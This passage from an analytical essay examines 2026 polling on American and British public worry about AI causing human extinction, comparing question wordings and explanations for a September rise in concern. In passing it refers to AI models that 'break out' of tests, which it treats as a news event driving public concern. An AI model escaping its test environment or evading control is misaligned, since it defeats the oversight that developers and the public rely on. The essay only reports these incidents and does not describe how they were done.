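The figures in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* span three years, so the resignation can't explain the whole rise. But some of the rise was probably recent. If liberals are about a quarter of American adults, a 19-point rise among them alone should add about five points to the national figure, yet in April 2026 that figure was about the same as in 2023. Either other groups had become less concerned by then, or much of the rise among liberals came later, during a summer that included the break-outs and the staff letter. This inference is rough because the April poll had a margin of error of 3.8 points.

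Liberals began slightly less concerned about AI than conservatives and ended up far more concerned, as happened with Democrats and COVID-19 in early 2020. People who expected AI safety to become a partisan issue seem to have been at least partly right.

The size of the partisan split depends on the question. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers polling from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. A few days earlier, the research firm Public First ran a poll for the news site Politico that grouped respondents by their 2024 vote. On each side, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The share who saw at least a moderate risk of this was 72% on the left and 61% on the right.

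Politicians did not divide strictly by party either. Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, called for federal action on AI, as Sanders did. In 2020, Trump's remarks playing down the virus may have helped keep Republicans calm. So his opposition to regulating AI could matter more to Republican voters than Bannon's support for it, but none of the polls tests this.

### Why 45%, 63% and 73% do not form a trend

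The three pollsters asked different questions about extinction, so their headline figures can't be read as a trend. YouGov found 45% in April, Public First found 63% in mid-September and Quinnipiac found 73% by the end of that month.

YouGov asked about the possibility that AI *will* cause the end of the human race. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". It's easier to say yes to the second question, since something can threaten human survival without ending it. Public First did not ask about concern. Its 63% combines the 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity with the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction might reasonably call that a moderate or even a significant risk. Without the moderate group, the headline figure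 would have been 37%.

The answer options also affect the gap between the two polls. In YouGov's poll 18% said they were not sure, but only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Among those who chose an answer, 54% were concerned in YouGov's poll and 74% in Quinnipiac's. Leaving out the respondents who didn't choose an answer reduces the gap from 28 points to 20, before allowing for the difference in wording.

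Quinnipiac's 73% is also less striking because Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had already found in March that 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general. Many people may give similar answers whenever they are asked whether AI worries them, whatever the specific danger. In the September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own, which was the danger Coxon had mainly warned about.

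Support for restrictions on AI was high in September, but it had already been high in April. In April 75% told YouGov that AI should be more regulated, including 48% who wanted much more regulation. In September 86% told Quinnipiac that companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. These questions differ, so the higher figure is not evidence of a rise. Support was lower for stronger measures. In the Politico poll 48% favoured a pause in development and 31% opposed one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, although most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

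There is less evidence from Britain. In April 2026 King's College London found that 41% of people in the United Kingdom were afraid of AI and only 24% thought it was positive for humanity. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry after the September warnings. A rise in worry in Britain at the same time as the American news would be consistent with people reacting to the same event, but the two polls asked different questions, so comparing them can't show how large the rise was.

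### Did AI become a priority?

Before September, few voters treated AI as an urgent problem. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Believing that AI would probably kill everyone seems to have made almost no difference to whether voters ranked it among their top issues. In the poll, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did, or 7% of everyone who expected extinction. Another 4% named AI but did not think extinction likely, which is about 5% of the remaining voters. These figures are approximate because of rounding.

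Perhaps these voters did not mean their answer literally, or they thought politicians could do nothing about the danger. Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, suggested that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Voters opposed bans on automation in most industries, but not in the two most exposed to AI, software engineering and manufacturing. Jain compared this with the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights throughout the United States. Polls showed beforehand that ending it would be unpopular, but not how badly this would hurt Republicans at the next election. Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis for the danger of AI to jump in priority.

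The September figures do not show whether the resignation was enough. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, and 23% said the opposite. Respondents were choosing between two goals for AI, so the result does not measure how they rank AI against the cost of living. A voter who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about human survival could still vote in November based on food prices.

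Public concern about AI in September 2026 looks more like concern about COVID-19 in February 2020 than in March 2020. In February, many people were concerned about the virus but few felt that it was urgent. This does not mean that urgency about AI must suddenly rise too, since many dangers stay at this stage for years.

### New belief, hidden concern or a burst of attention?

A burst of attention fits the evidence best. Views rose enormously within a day, but answers to the questions that Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac had asked before barely changed. The reaction also followed a single event and reached politicians in two countries almost at once, as the common-shock explanation predicts. But a common shock doesn't fully explain the reaction, because the break-outs, the staff letter and the warnings from OpenAI's leaders had already been in the news.

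Some people probably did come to believe something new. The rise among liberals is too large to be chance, and the evidence had changed, since a model that breaks out of a test is a more concrete reason for worry than a prediction. A national rise of about five points would be consistent with the answers to all the repeated questions. The polls don't support a tipping point at which most previously calm people became alarmed within days.

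Hidden concern explains the behaviour of insiders better than that of the public, which had been telling pollsters about its fears since 2023. Marks and Hubinger said openly what Coxon had accused their colleagues of saying only in private, and once several insiders had spoken, it became safer for others to agree. It may have become safer for politicians too. But insiders' concern was only partly hidden, because more than 1,100 employees had signed the July letter.

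People who were privately worried in April may still have thought that few others were. None of the polls asked respondents to guess how many others were worried. In September, both the progressive Common Dreams and the conservative Blaze Media reported that most Americans saw a risk of AI destroying humanity. Their readers learned how common the worry was, even if they learned nothing new about AI. If many had underestimated it, this could make them readier to raise the subject or support a law without changing their own estimate of the danger. Pollsters could check for such underestimates by asking people how many others they think are worried, as Sparkman and colleagues did for climate policy.

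The models' sharpest prediction is that concern will fade once the news has passed if a common shock caused the jump, but stay high if a cascade with hysteresis did. All the polls on the episode date from September, which is too early to tell these apart. The most useful measurement would be to repeat YouGov's extinction question several months later, in its original wording. If AI's abilities kept growing in the meantime, though, concern could stay high because of new evidence rather than hysteresis.
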